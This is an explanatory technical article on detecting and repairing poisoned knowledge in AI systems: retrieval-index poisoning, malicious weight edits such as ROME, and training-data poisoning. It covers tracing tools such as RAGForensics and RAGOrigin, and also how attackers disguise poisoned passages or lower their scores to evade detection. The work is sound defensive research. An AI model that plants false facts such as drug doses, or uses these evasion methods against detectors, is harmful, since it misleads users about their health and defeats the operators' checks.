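# Detecting and repairing compromised knowledge in retrieval indexes, edited weights and retrained models

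## What does it mean for an AI system's knowledge to be compromised, and then recovered?

An AI system's knowledge is compromised when an attacker plants false information in a place the system draws its answers from. Recovery means noticing the false answers, finding and removing what the attacker planted, and checking that the system is sound again. How hard this is depends mostly on where the knowledge is stored. Finding a false sentence in a database is very different from finding a false fact in a neural network's parameters, and the two need different repairs.

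### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge fetched on demand

A language model learns by adjusting its weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine which word it produces next. Facts in the training text end up in those numbers in some form, so a trained model can name the capital of France without looking it up. Researchers call this parametric knowledge.

The other kind of knowledge is stored outside the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the vectors were stored in a searchable retrieval index. When a question arrives, the system also encodes it as a vector, scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors, and passes the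 K highest-scoring passages (the top-K) to the model with the question. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes current systems as keeping this basic layout.

Lewis and colleagues showed that swapping a model's retrieval index can update its answers without retraining. They built one index from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a 2018 copy, then asked the same model who held 82 political offices that had changed hands in between. The model named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the index matched the year in question, but only 12% and 4% in the two mismatched cases. They describe the index as both "human-readable" and "human-writable".

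A fact stored in a model's weights, such as a dose, can't be read directly from the weight file. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge stored this way is also expensive to update, and that the origin of any one fact is hard to trace. Researchers have tied particular facts to particular parameters, but according to *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), those studies do not explain how a model gets from a question to the stored fact when it answers.

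### One false dose, three ways in

Suppose a medicine, drug A, has a maximum daily dose of 40 mg, and an attacker wants the system to say it is 400 mg. Three update routes can change what the system knows, and the attacker has write access to whichever one is being discussed.

The attacker adds a poisoned passage to the retrieval index, written so that the retriever will fetch it for a chosen question and the model will be led to a false answer. The index stores the passage as ordinary text next to its vector, so anyone with access can open it and read "400 mg".

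The model may not repeat the wrong figure, because its weights may hold the right one. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this partly on drug doses, taking 249 dosage questions from a medical reference site and multiplying the dose in the accompanying text by factors from 0.1 to 10. Across all six of the paper's subject areas, GPT-4o adopted the wrong figure from the text in 61% of the cases where its own unaided answer was right, and Claude Opus did so in 31%. The models adopted extreme figures less often. For olanzapine, with a true maximum of 30 mg in the test material, GPT-4o accepted 45 mg but not 300 mg, so a model may reject a tenfold error in the text for a familiar drug. The models also followed the text more readily when they were less sure of their own answer, so the example assumes that drug A is obscure. Newer models can be misled too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric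 Conflict* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that call for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text to the contrary.

A weight edit changes the model itself. It treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (drug A, maximum daily dose, 40 mg), and replaces the object. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this with a change to a single weight matrix. Their method, ROME, treats one layer in the middle of the network as a lookup table, where a vector for the subject acts as the key and a vector for what the model associates with that subject acts as the value. The editor computes a key $k_*$ for the subject, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new object, and writes the pair into the layer's matrix $W$:

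$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which lets the formula disturb other associations as little as possible, and the vector $\Lambda$ makes the new matrix return exactly $v_*$ when it receives $k_*$. The update matrix is the edited matrix minus the original. In ROME it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The paper's running example changes the model's location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, and the same procedure changes 40 mg to 400 mg.

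If the model had never held a dose for drug A, the edit would add one. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls changing an existing fact modification and adding a new one injection. A repair has to restore the earlier fact after a modification, and the absence of one after an injection. People cannot read either kind of edit in the weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of editing, that ROME needs one example, alters at most 1% of the weights and leaves the model's speed unchanged, so users have little to help them tell an edited fact from a learned one.

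Training on new data is the slowest way to plant a fact. The attacker slips documents giving the 400 mg figure into the data that a developer uses to train a model from scratch or to continue training an existing one (fine-tuning). *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that much of this data comes from the public web, where outsiders can easily alter it. In principle, a person can read the poisoned documents in the dataset, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, put the usual scale at trillions of uncurated tokens (word fragments). After training, the false dose is also in the weights, and full fine-tuning may have adjusted every one of them. The documents are still evidence of what happened, but deleting them does not change the model.

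### Four stages, and what accumulates meanwhile

The revised guide to handling security incidents from the US standards agency NIST (2025) divides the work on each incident into detection, response and recovery. For planted knowledge, it helps to use four stages instead (detect, locate, remove and verify), because finding the false content and removing it can take very different amounts of time.

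Detection time runs from the moment the false fact goes live to the moment someone, often a user, recognises a wrong answer as a possible attack. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a feedback button that lets users report a misgeneration event, which is a question paired with the wrong answer they received. Youssef and colleagues warn that users who notice an odd answer may blame a poor model, so they may never report it. A report may also be a false alarm, because models make mistakes without being attacked.

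Locating means tracing a misgeneration event back to the passage, weights or training documents that caused it. How long this takes depends on how much there is to search and whether anyone can read it. In a retrieval index, the search can start with the few passages the retriever fetches for the reported question, but there is no such shortlist for weights.

Removing compromised knowledge can take a moment if it only requires deleting a row from a database, or as long as a whole training run if it requires retraining the model. Corrective unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the effect of manipulated data, may be able to replace retraining.

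Verification is the stage that a hurried operator is most likely to skip. Under NIST's recovery outcomes, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *RC — Recover*, organisations should check the integrity of backups before restoring from them and of the restored system afterwards. The first check matters because a backup of the index from the day after the attack will bring back the 400 mg passage. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), knowledge-editing researchers have traditionally judged an edit on the original question, on paraphrases of it and on unrelated questions. An operator can use the same three sets to test the system's answers after a repair.

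While all this goes on, the system keeps answering. The exposure, meaning the number of wrong answers that reach users, is

$$\text{wrong answers served} = \text{relevant questions per day} \times \text{days until the repair is verified}$$

with the days counted from the moment the false fact went live, so that they are the sum of the four stage times. Suppose 50 people a day ask for drug A's maximum dose. Nine days pass before anyone recognises the problem, and locating, removing and verifying take a day each. That makes 50 × 12 = 600 wrong answers. If detection had taken two days instead of nine, the figure would be 250. Instant removal, by comparison, would have saved only 50.

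The formula gives an upper bound on the number of wrong answers. It assumes that every relevant question gets the wrong answer, which the *ClashEval* results make doubtful for the index. It also counts wrong answers until the removal is verified, although a successful removal stops them a little earlier. The count continues until then because wrong answers persist after a failed removal, and nobody can tell whether a removal worked until somebody checks.

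### Three standards of repair

Under NIST's outcomes, organisations should also declare the end of recovery based on criteria. For planted knowledge, they can set the criterion at three levels of strictness.

The lowest standard for recovery is that the system stops giving the reported wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues use this standard for RAGForensics, their traceback system for retrieval indexes. Its goal is to find the passages whose deletion minimises the share of reported questions that still get the reported wrong answer. Anyone can check whether a repair meets this standard by asking the questions again, and the user who complained will be satisfied.

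A stricter standard requires that the planted content be gone. An index meets this standard if the poisoned passage is no longer in the store. The standard is harder even to define for weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes methods that remove the influence of data from a model's parameters from methods that suppress information in its outputs. A filter that blocks any reply containing "400 mg" only suppresses the output and does not change the weights the attacker altered.

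The strictest is that the system behaves as if the attack had never happened. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on terminology, argue that the phrase "machine unlearning" should mean only this. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to forget, here the poisoned documents. Imagine retraining from scratch on $D$ without $F$. The repair succeeds if the repaired model is indistinguishable from the retrained one. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between the distributions of models that each procedure would produce, written $\mathcal{L}$. Since exact equality is rarely attainable for large models, they also allow a tolerance $\tau$:

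$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the repaired model and $\Theta_R$ the retrained one. One can hold the other routes to the same standard, and there the point of comparison is much easier to come by. It is the index as it would stand without the passage, or the weight matrix as it was before the edit.

A repair can fall short of this in two ways. It can leave residue, which is any effect of the attack that remains afterwards, and it can cause collateral loss, which is sound knowledge or ability that the repair destroys. A repair can involve a good deal of both and still meet the lowest standard, because that standard covers only one answer.

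Suppose the developer trains the model further until the question "What is the maximum daily dose of drug A?" yields 40 mg. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that a model can rely on distinct sets of parameters for the same fact in different tasks. The model could therefore still use 400 mg when asked to check a prescription or count how many tablets a patient may take. Yoon and colleagues collect cases from unlearning research in which supposedly forgotten material came back after a paraphrase, a question in another language, a little extra training or storing the weights at lower precision. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most of 12 unlearning methods left the information recoverable in the models' intermediate layers, but it tested image classifiers, so the result applies to language models only by analogy. If a malicious edit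 survives fine-tuning, every model built on the edited one may inherit it, according to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025). An operator also can't rely on a correct passage in the index to make up for a corrupted model, because models often disregard supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

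Collateral loss is easiest to see in a model that now refuses every question about drug A. It no longer gives the 400 mg answer, but it also no longer gives the correct answers about side effects and interactions, which a model retrained without the poisoned documents would still give. Most repairs are less crude, and reducing one of the two losses tends to increase the other. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) repaired poisoned summarisation models with gradient ascent, which amounts to running training backwards on the poisoned examples. This recovered between 83% and 87% of normal behaviour, and the quality of summaries on clean data never fell by more than 5%. The loss stayed small because the procedure was stopped early, before it began to damage sound abilities.

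*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, treats suppression as the pragmatic alternative to true removal. It holds that true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which takes a lot of computation and may harm the model, and that complete erasure is hard to guarantee. For a wrong drug dose, suppression seems right as a first step, since a filter can reduce exposure on the day the error is reported, but it is a poor final fix for the reasons above.

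Even a repair that meets the strictest standard may not produce correct answers. When GPT-4o had no text to consult, it gave 20 mg for olanzapine, but the reference dose was 30 mg. If someone had attacked that model and then repaired it perfectly, it would have gone back to answering 20 mg. If the model held no dose for drug A before the attack, a perfect repair leaves it with none. Supplying the 40 mg dose is a new update, which has to go in by one of the same three routes.

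## How are poisoned passages found in a retrieval index?

Once someone reports a wrong answer, an investigator can often find the passage behind it in seconds, even in an index of several million passages. A poisoned passage must meet two conditions to do harm, and meeting them makes it stand out. Finding it before anyone complains is much harder, because the investigator has no wrong answer to work back from.

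### Two conditions for a working attack

The retriever has to rank the passage in the top-K for the question the attacker cares about, because the model never sees anything ranked lower. The passage then has to push the model to the false answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, write the two conditions as one optimisation problem:

$$\max_{h}\ \mathbb{P}_{\text{LLM}}\big(t \mid q,\ \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}\cup\{h\}, K)\big)$$

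Here $q$ is the question, $t$ the false answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the index and $h$ the passage the attacker adds. $\mathcal{R}$ returns the top-K passages for the question. The attacker looks for the $h$ that makes $t$ most likely, but $h$ has no effect unless $\mathcal{R}$ returns it.

To cause a wrong answer, a poisoned passage must be retrieved for the target question and make the false answer more likely. Few other passages do both. If an attacker puts the false claim "drug A: 400 mg" into a passage about warehouse temperatures, the retriever won't fetch it for a question about doses. A legitimate passage about drug A may sit close to the question, but it won't make "400 mg" more likely. In PoisonedRAG, a published attack that researchers often use as a test case, one part of each poisoned passage gets it retrieved and another part leads the model to the false claim. In the simplest version,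 the first part is a copy of the question.

An investigator doesn't have to look inside the model or the retriever, because the attack changes neither. The tracing tools described below are designed for an operator who can read every passage but can only send queries to the retriever and the model. Many companies are in this position because they rent both from a supplier.

### What the system has to log

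Tracing a poisoned passage requires at least a record of the question and the wrong answer. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, the two tools that trace whole passages, need nothing else because they rerun the retriever on the current index. The record doesn't have to match the attacker's wording. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on questions that paraphrased the attacker's and on reports that paraphrased the wrong answer, and it classified at least 98% of passages correctly in both cases.

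The index may change between the wrong answer and the investigation. RAGOrigin's accuracy again stayed at 98% or more when ten relevant passages per question were added in that interval. But the test did not cover an attacker who deletes the poisoned passage after it causes the wrong answer, or a nightly refresh that overwrites it. Running the retriever again would then not find the passage, and the only evidence would be whatever the system logged at the time of the answer.

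For every question, the system in Cui and Liu's *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) logs the answer, the ranked list of retrieved passages with their identifiers, and which passages went into the prompt. It also logs the full text of the prompt and the character positions where each passage starts and ends. The exact text matters because an identifier only points to what the index holds today, and the passage may have changed since the question was answered. This logging takes no extra calls to the model. Recording the model's version and settings would also be sensible, since a newer model may not repeat the error when an investigator replays the prompt.

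### RAGForensics: reading the passages one by one

RAGForensics, the traceback system that Zhang and colleagues built, works through each reported question in a loop:

1. Retrieve the top-K passages for the question.
2. Give a language model, the judge, one passage at a time together with the question and the reported answer, and ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer.
3. Set aside the passages that get a yes, and count those that get a no as benign.
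4. Retrieve again from the index without the passages already set aside, and stop once K benign passages remain.

Suppose K is 5 and the attacker has planted five passages about drug A. The first retrieval returns all five, and the judge links each of them to "400 mg". The next retrieval returns five passages that give 40 mg or don't mention the dose. The judge flags none of them, so the search ends after ten judgements.

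The prompt tells the judge to ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is true. Zhang and colleagues did this because a model with safety training may refuse to classify a false or harmful text. Because the judge ignores whether the answer is true, it can't tell a poisoned passage from an honest one that contains the same mistake. If a careless editor had typed 400 mg, RAGForensics would flag that passage too.

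They tested the system on three question-answering datasets: Natural Questions (real Google queries), MS-MARCO (Bing queries) and HotpotQA (questions people wrote to require several steps of reasoning). They ran three attacks on each dataset, each adding five poisoned passages per question. Two were versions of PoisonedRAG, one with access to the retriever's parameters and one without, and the third planted an instruction instead of a false claim. For each combination of attack and dataset, they collected 50 questions on which the attack had succeeded, 450 in all. GPT-4o-mini was both the answering model and the judge.

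The table gives the lowest and highest result for each method across the nine combinations. Accuracy is the share of examined passages that the method classified correctly. The false positive rate is the share of benign passages that it flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of poisoned passages that it missed.

| Method | How it picks out poisoned passages | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
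|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | A judge model reads each passage | 97.4–99.6% | 0.4–2.7% | 0–3.2% |
| Explanation | The answering model names the passages it used | 83.4–100% | 0–2.6% | 0–33.3% |
| Response keywords | The model answers from each passage alone, and the method looks for a match with the wrong answer | 53.8–84.9% | 0.7–18.1% | 23.9–83.8% |
| Passage keywords | The method looks for a match in the passage itself | 40.2–87.5% | 8.9–49.2% | 0–71.9% |
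| Clustering | A model sorts the passages into two groups and tests each group | 66.6–100% | 0–21.7% | 0–63.3% |
| Perplexity, lower threshold | The text is more surprising than 90% of a sample of the index | 16.7–68.2% | 0–79.7% | 0–100% |
| Perplexity, higher threshold | The text is more surprising than the whole sample | 0–86.2% | 0–85.6% | 27.6–100% |

Zhang and colleagues adapted the alternatives to trace poisoned passages in retrieval indexes. Clustering came from a method for tracing poisoned training data, and the others were defences. The explanation method did slightly better than RAGForensics against planted instructions on two of the three datasets. RAGForensics therefore has an advantage mainly against the PoisonedRAG attacks, where the explanation method missed between 17% and 33% of the poisoned passages.

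With a false positive rate of 2.7%, the system wrongly flags about one benign passage in every seven reports, because the search continues until it has found five benign passages. Raising the number of poisoned passages per question from 5 to 40 made little difference. Changing the judge also made little difference in most cases, but in one combination with GPT-4o as the judge, the system missed 7.6% of poisoned passages.

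RAGForensics works only on targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular answer to one particular question. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the system to give any wrong answer. The wrong answers are then more or less random, and knowing one of them is not enough to identify the passages that produced it.

### RAGOrigin: scoring the passages

The RAGForensics team later built RAGOrigin, which uses measurements instead of the judge's verdict and searches the ranking beyond the top-K passages.

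RAGOrigin searches beyond the retrieved passages because a poisoned passage ranked seventh has no effect now but moves into the top five once the investigator deletes the ones above it. It ranks every passage in the index by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into blocks of K passages. Starting with the top block, it gives the model the question and one block at a time, and a language model compares each answer with the reported wrong one. The search stops when only half of the blocks tried reproduce the wrong answer. With K set to five, if five poisoned passages fill the top block for drug A, the next block produces a different answer and the search stops at ten passages. If fifty fill the first ten blocks, it continues through twenty blocks. The set of suspects therefore grows with the attack, but it usually contains no more than a few dozen passages.

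RAGOrigin then computes three scores for each suspect passage $u$:

- Embedding similarity, $\mathrm{ES}(u)$, is the retriever's own measure of how close the passage is to the question.
- Semantic correlation, $\mathrm{SC}(u)$, measures how well a small language model can predict the words of the question after reading the passage.
- Generation influence, $\mathrm{GC}(u)$, measures how well the same model can predict the reported wrong answer after reading the passage and the question.

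The small model stands in for the answering model, whose probabilities the operator may not be able to see. If the reported answer $r$ consists of the tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the generation score is their average log probability:

$$\mathrm{GC}(u)=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{j=1}^{|r|}\log \mathbb{P}(r_j \mid u, q, r_{<j})$$

A passage that contains "400 mg" makes those tokens easy to predict and gets a high score. $\mathrm{SC}$ has the same form, with the question's tokens in place of the answer's. Retrievers are known to sometimes give irrelevant passages a high similarity, and $\mathrm{SC}$ guards against this.

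The three scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin normalises each one by subtracting its mean over the suspect passages and dividing by its standard deviation. The responsibility score is the average:

$$\mathrm{RS}(u)=\frac{\overline{\mathrm{ES}}(u)+\overline{\mathrm{SC}}(u)+\overline{\mathrm{GC}}(u)}{3}$$

Finally, k-means clustering splits the suspects into two groups by this score, and RAGOrigin labels the group with the higher average as poisoned. Nobody has to choose a threshold or know how many passages the attacker planted. But k-means always returns two groups, so RAGOrigin flags some passages even when none are poisoned.

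Zhang and colleagues checked what each part of this design adds. With any one score alone, the method flagged up to 15% of benign passages in some attacks, compared with at most 3% when it averaged the scores. When they limited the suspects to the top five, it missed up to 80% of the poisoned passages, probably because k-means always splits the suspects and so puts some in the "benign" group even if all five are poisoned.

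Tests of RAGOrigin covered nine published attacks on five datasets whose indexes held between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages, with 100 successful attacks for each combination. RAGOrigin flagged no more than 3% of benign passages and missed no more than about 1% of poisoned ones. The tests also included six harder attacks, several of which exploited knowledge of how RAGOrigin works. Some diluted the poisoned passage with other text, and some altered it to lower its scores. Accuracy on Natural Questions stayed at 97% or more under the three strategies applied to all nine published attacks. An attack that works only when several poisoned passages reach the model together lowered accuracy to 96% on one dataset.

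The scores are hard to evade partly because an attacker can't lower all of them at once. Making a passage less similar to the question would help it avoid detection by $\mathrm{ES}$, but the retriever would also be less likely to fetch it. One attack reduced the generation score, but the two scores that measure closeness to the question still separated the poisoned passages from the rest.

When Zhang and colleagues merged three indexes into one of 16.7 million passages, accuracy was still at least 98% for each of the nine published attacks. Tracing one event took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with about 1.3 seconds to answer an ordinary question. A smaller operator with fewer processors would probably wait longer. The calls to GPT-4o-mini cost at most $0.0004 per event, a figure that does not seem to include the hardware.

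RAGOrigin depends on honest reports. If an attacker reported the correct answer, 40 mg, as a mistake, the tool would flag the passages that support it for deletion. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the flagged passages, and a pharmacist would notice this problem at once.

### Two tests of RAGForensics that seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues report in the RAGOrigin paper that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between a poisoned passage and the answer. Their earlier paper found that it withstood attackers who knew exactly how it worked. Both findings can be right because the two papers tested different attacks.

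The earlier test disguised passages from the three original attacks, either by adding a misleading statement about what the passage was for or by mixing the correct answer in with the false one. Without a defence, the disguised passages produced the attacker's answer for 40% to 98% of questions. RAGForensics still classified at least 96.4% of passages correctly and missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned ones.

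The later test used the nine published attacks. Five of them plant a particular false answer, and against these RAGForensics had an accuracy of at least 95% on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The other four make the system refuse to answer. On the same two datasets, RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the passages that caused the refusals. After the team deleted the passages it had found, the system still refused to answer 55% to 97% of questions across the five datasets.

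The type of attack accounts for this, not the other differences between the tests. Both tests used GPT-4o-mini, a K of 5 and five poisoned passages per question. The retrievers differed, but when the team repeated the later test with the earlier test's retriever, RAGForensics still missed at least 68% of the refusal passages. A passage that plants the answer 400 mg has to state or imply 400 mg, so a judge that reads it can see the connection, but a passage can provoke a refusal without resembling one.

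Zhang and colleagues think the instructions embedded in the refusal passages mislead the judge. They also adapted a defence called RobustRAG for tracing. It runs the model on each passage separately and compares the output with the reported answer, and it was between 96% and 100% accurate on the same four attacks. So it seems safer to observe what a passage makes the model do than to ask a model to judge it. RAGOrigin's generation score also measures the model's behaviour. RobustRAG did worse on planted answers, though, where it flagged up to 47% of benign passages.

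Disguise alone had a limited effect on RAGForensics. When the team disguised the five answer-planting attacks in the later test, RAGForensics was at least 94% accurate on Natural Questions in all but one case, where it was 85% accurate. Either tool should therefore find the passages that give the false dose of drug A. If the attacker instead wanted the system to refuse every question about an overdose of drug A, only RAGOrigin would be reliable.

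General-purpose attribution tools are less accurate than RAGOrigin at finding poisoned passages. ContextCite and AttriBoT, which estimate how much each passage contributed to an answer, reached at most 76% and 69% accuracy on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the tools' use of a single measure, but that can't be the whole explanation, because each of RAGOrigin's scores reached at least 89% when used alone.

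### Errors that no attacker caused

A report may be a false alarm, so an investigator also has to decide whether an attack caused it. Each tool includes a test for this.

After RAGForensics flags passages, the investigator removes them and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack caused it. They give no accuracy figure for this test, which depends on RAGForensics having found the poisoned passages. In a refusal attack it misses most of them, so the refusal would usually return and the test would wrongly rule out an attack.

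The RAGOrigin test is quicker because it is done before any tracing. The investigator asks the model the question without any passages, and if it gives the same wrong answer, the model itself is the source of the error. Zhang and colleagues tried the test on 100 errors per dataset that poisoning had not caused, and it identified 97% of them. It would catch errors like GPT-4o's answer of 20 mg for olanzapine, which the model gave without any passages.

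The 97% figure covers only errors in systems that nobody had attacked. It does not show how often the test would mistake a real attack for an ordinary error, which could happen if the attacker planted a mistake that the model already makes. When a passage contains a wrong number by accident, both tests wrongly point to an attack, because the model answers correctly without the passage and the error disappears after deletion. The operator has to check where the passage came from to decide whether someone planted the number on purpose, but has to remove or correct it either way.

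### RAGCharacter: finding the false words inside a passage

A poisoned passage may contain 300 words of sound advice on drug A and one altered number, so deleting the whole passage would also remove the advice. Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, looks for the span of text inside the passage that caused the wrong answer. It masks part of the logged prompt, replays the prompt, and checks whether the wrong answer disappears.

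RAGCharacter first finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, masks only the answer's characters, and replays the prompt. If the model no longer says 400 mg, the search ends. Otherwise, RAGCharacter masks up to five whole passages one at a time and selects the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most. Within that passage it tests up to five sentences, then up to twelve shorter phrases. It then repeatedly halves the best candidate, keeping the shorter piece as long as masking it still suppresses the wrong answer. A round takes at most about 30 replays. If the model still gives the wrong answer, RAGCharacter starts another round with the earlier masks in place, up to three rounds in total.

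The result includes both the span that best explains where the wrong answer came from, which goes into the incident report, and the smallest span whose masking stops the error. These spans can differ because masking a single connecting word may stop the model from repeating a false claim that is still on the page.

Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO with five attacks and six answering models. They compared the span it reported with the text the attacker had planted, character by character, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Averaged over the models, the scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. At most 13% of the reported characters lay outside the planted text on Natural Questions, and at most 23% on MS-MARCO.

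RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored below 0.14 on Natural Questions in the same comparison, but they mark whole passages, so a low score doesn't mean they chose the wrong passage. Cui and Liu also extended both methods to pick out a span, which allows a fairer comparison. On Natural Questions, with four open-weight models, the extended RAGForensics scored 0.36 to 0.72 and the extended RAGOrigin 0.38 to 0.82, while RAGCharacter scored 0.85 to 0.98. Cui and Liu describe their extensions as best-effort adaptations, so the gap could shrink if the original developers built their own.

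The scores cover only cases in which the model repeated a planted answer, and models differed widely in how often they did. Gemma, a small open model from Google, repeated planted answers for 86% to 95% of attacked questions on Natural Questions. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini did so for 3% to 10% of questions across both datasets and declined to answer nearly all the rest. A cautious model protects users from the false dose, but it leaves many of them without an answer and gives the investigator fewer cases to trace.

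RAGCharacter has limits that affect repair. It uses the wrong answer to decide where to look, so it suits attacks that state the false claim openly. It also assumes that the harmful text forms one or a few continuous spans. Because it replays a fixed log, it can't guarantee that the system will behave correctly after the operator edits the passage and the retriever reranks the passages.

### Detection before anyone complains

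In the drug A example, nine days pass before anyone recognises the problem. Fast tracing doesn't shorten that delay, so it reduces the number of wrong answers only from 600 to 550.

The oldest idea for catching a poisoned passage sooner is to measure its perplexity, or how surprising the text is to a language model. Garbled text scores higher than fluent text. An operator can compute perplexity for every passage that enters the index without waiting for a question, but the results are erratic. Zhang and colleagues flagged any passage whose perplexity exceeded the highest value among 1,000 random clean passages. On Natural Questions, this filter missed every poisoned passage from all nine attacks. On HotpotQA, it caught almost everything from three of the attacks but nothing from the simpler version of PoisonedRAG.

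Attacks that optimise a passage token by token often leave conspicuous strings, which measuring perplexity can reveal. But a language model can write a false claim in ordinary prose, such as "The maximum daily dose of drug A is 400 mg". Cui and Liu include an attack that produces readable passages and ensures that the retriever fetches them.

Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned passages but also flags more benign ones. In the RAGForensics experiments, removing passages above the 90% threshold completely stopped two of the three attacks on MS-MARCO, but the filter also flagged 72% of the benign candidates. A filter at that threshold is set to flag a tenth of the whole index. For Natural Questions, with 2.7 million passages, that means checking about 270,000 passages to find five poisoned ones.

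Another filter checks the length, or norm, of a passage's vector. Retrievers that score by dot product tend to give long vectors higher scores, so poisoned passages often have unusually long ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a norm filter missed between 37% and 100% of poisoned passages on Natural Questions, including every passage from the four refusal attacks. Their system ranked passages by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so an attacker had little to gain from a long vector.

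Other detectors examine the answering model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes a prompt. RevPRAG, which Cui and Liu class as a detector and not as a removal tool, belongs to this group. These values should differ when poisoned text is driving the answer, so the operator could stop the answer before the user sees it. This avoids the weakness of perplexity checks, which fluent poisoned text can pass, because the detector examines the model's response to the text. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a closed model doesn't have. Cui and Liu also describe Instruct-Detector, which uses signals from a model to find hidden instructions in retrieved documents and discards those documents before the answering model reads them. It isn't designed to catch a passage that only states a false dose, because such a passage contains no instructions.

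Some defences reduce the harm without identifying the poisoned passage. In its original form, RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and keeps only the keywords that recur across the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested it on questions where the attack had always succeeded. The model still gave the attacker's answer to 28% to 50% of them on Natural Questions and 54% to about 80% on HotpotQA. RobustRAG relies on sound passages outnumbering poisoned ones, which may not be the case when an attacker plants five passages and the retriever returns only five (K = 5).

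An operator with a closed model can still detect errors without waiting for users to report them. Cui and Liu count monitoring as a source of misgeneration events alongside user feedback. In a simple version, the operator keeps a list of critical questions with verified answers, such as the maximum dose of every drug in the index, runs them through the system each night, and sends any mismatch to the tracing tool. For drug A, this would cut detection time from nine days to one at most. With tracing in seconds and a day each for removal and verification, wrong answers would fall from 600 to 150. The check protects only the questions on the list, so an attack on any other question would still go unnoticed until a user complained.

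## What remains after poisoned passages are deleted?

Deleting a traced passage normally keeps it out of the next search but doesn't erase it immediately. The operator also has to deal with poisoned passages that the tracing missed and copies of the false dose that a delete request doesn't reach.

### What a delete request does

Many vector databases find passages with a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). Each node is a passage's vector, linked to its nearest neighbours, and a search hops from node to node towards the question's vector. Removing a node means repairing the links around it, which requires many distance calculations, according to *Curator* (2024), a paper on indexes that several customers share. Databases therefore mark the passage as deleted, leave it out of the results and remove its node later.

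A passage can no longer be retrieved once the database marks it as deleted. The open-source vector database Qdrant ignores marked records in later queries. The Lucene search library also skips them in all later searches, according to Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents*. A design note for Milvus, another vector database, describes a search that checks a bitset, a row of ones and zeros that shows which entries are deleted.

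Passages marked as deleted can stay in storage long afterward, and each product has its own trigger for physically removing them. Qdrant divides its data into segments and rebuilds a segment without the marked records once their share passes a threshold, which is 0.2 in Qdrant's example. At that setting, a segment of 100,000 passages isn't rebuilt until about 20,000 have been deleted, so deleting five poisoned passages won't trigger a rebuild. Weaviate's *vector index* documentation page describes a cleanup that runs on a timer and may take longer as the index grows. In *Volume and objects size going up instead of down*, Weaviate user afstkla reported that more than 48 hours after a cleanup deleted over half the objects, disk use had not fallen.

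Lucene frees the space held by deleted documents only when it merges segments. For operators who can't wait, *Removing items from k-NN index*, a forum thread about the OpenSearch search engine, recommends forcing a merge that expunges deleted documents. Pinecone, a hosted vector database, clears unneeded files from each shard (a slice of the data) every four hours and makes a wider pass every week.

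In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into each of three systems and deleted 500 of them to see what remained on disk. ChromaDB's ordinary interface returned nothing for the deleted entries, but the team recovered all 500 vectors, almost identical to the originals, by reading the index file directly. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a search library, does not support deletion and returns an error if asked to remove an entry, so an operator has to filter out poisoned passages in separate code or rebuild the index without them. Weaviate's disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion, which suggests the vectors were still there, but the team could not read its file format to confirm this.

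Chakraborttii and colleagues treat these leftovers as a privacy risk, because a model can partly turn a vector back into text. A false dose is not private, so a passage marked as deleted does less harm here if no search returns it. It can still affect which other passages a search finds, because the search still passes through marked nodes. The team deleted 50 of 1,000 vectors and ran queries very close to them. They report that 95% of the result sets differed between marking the vectors and truly removing them.

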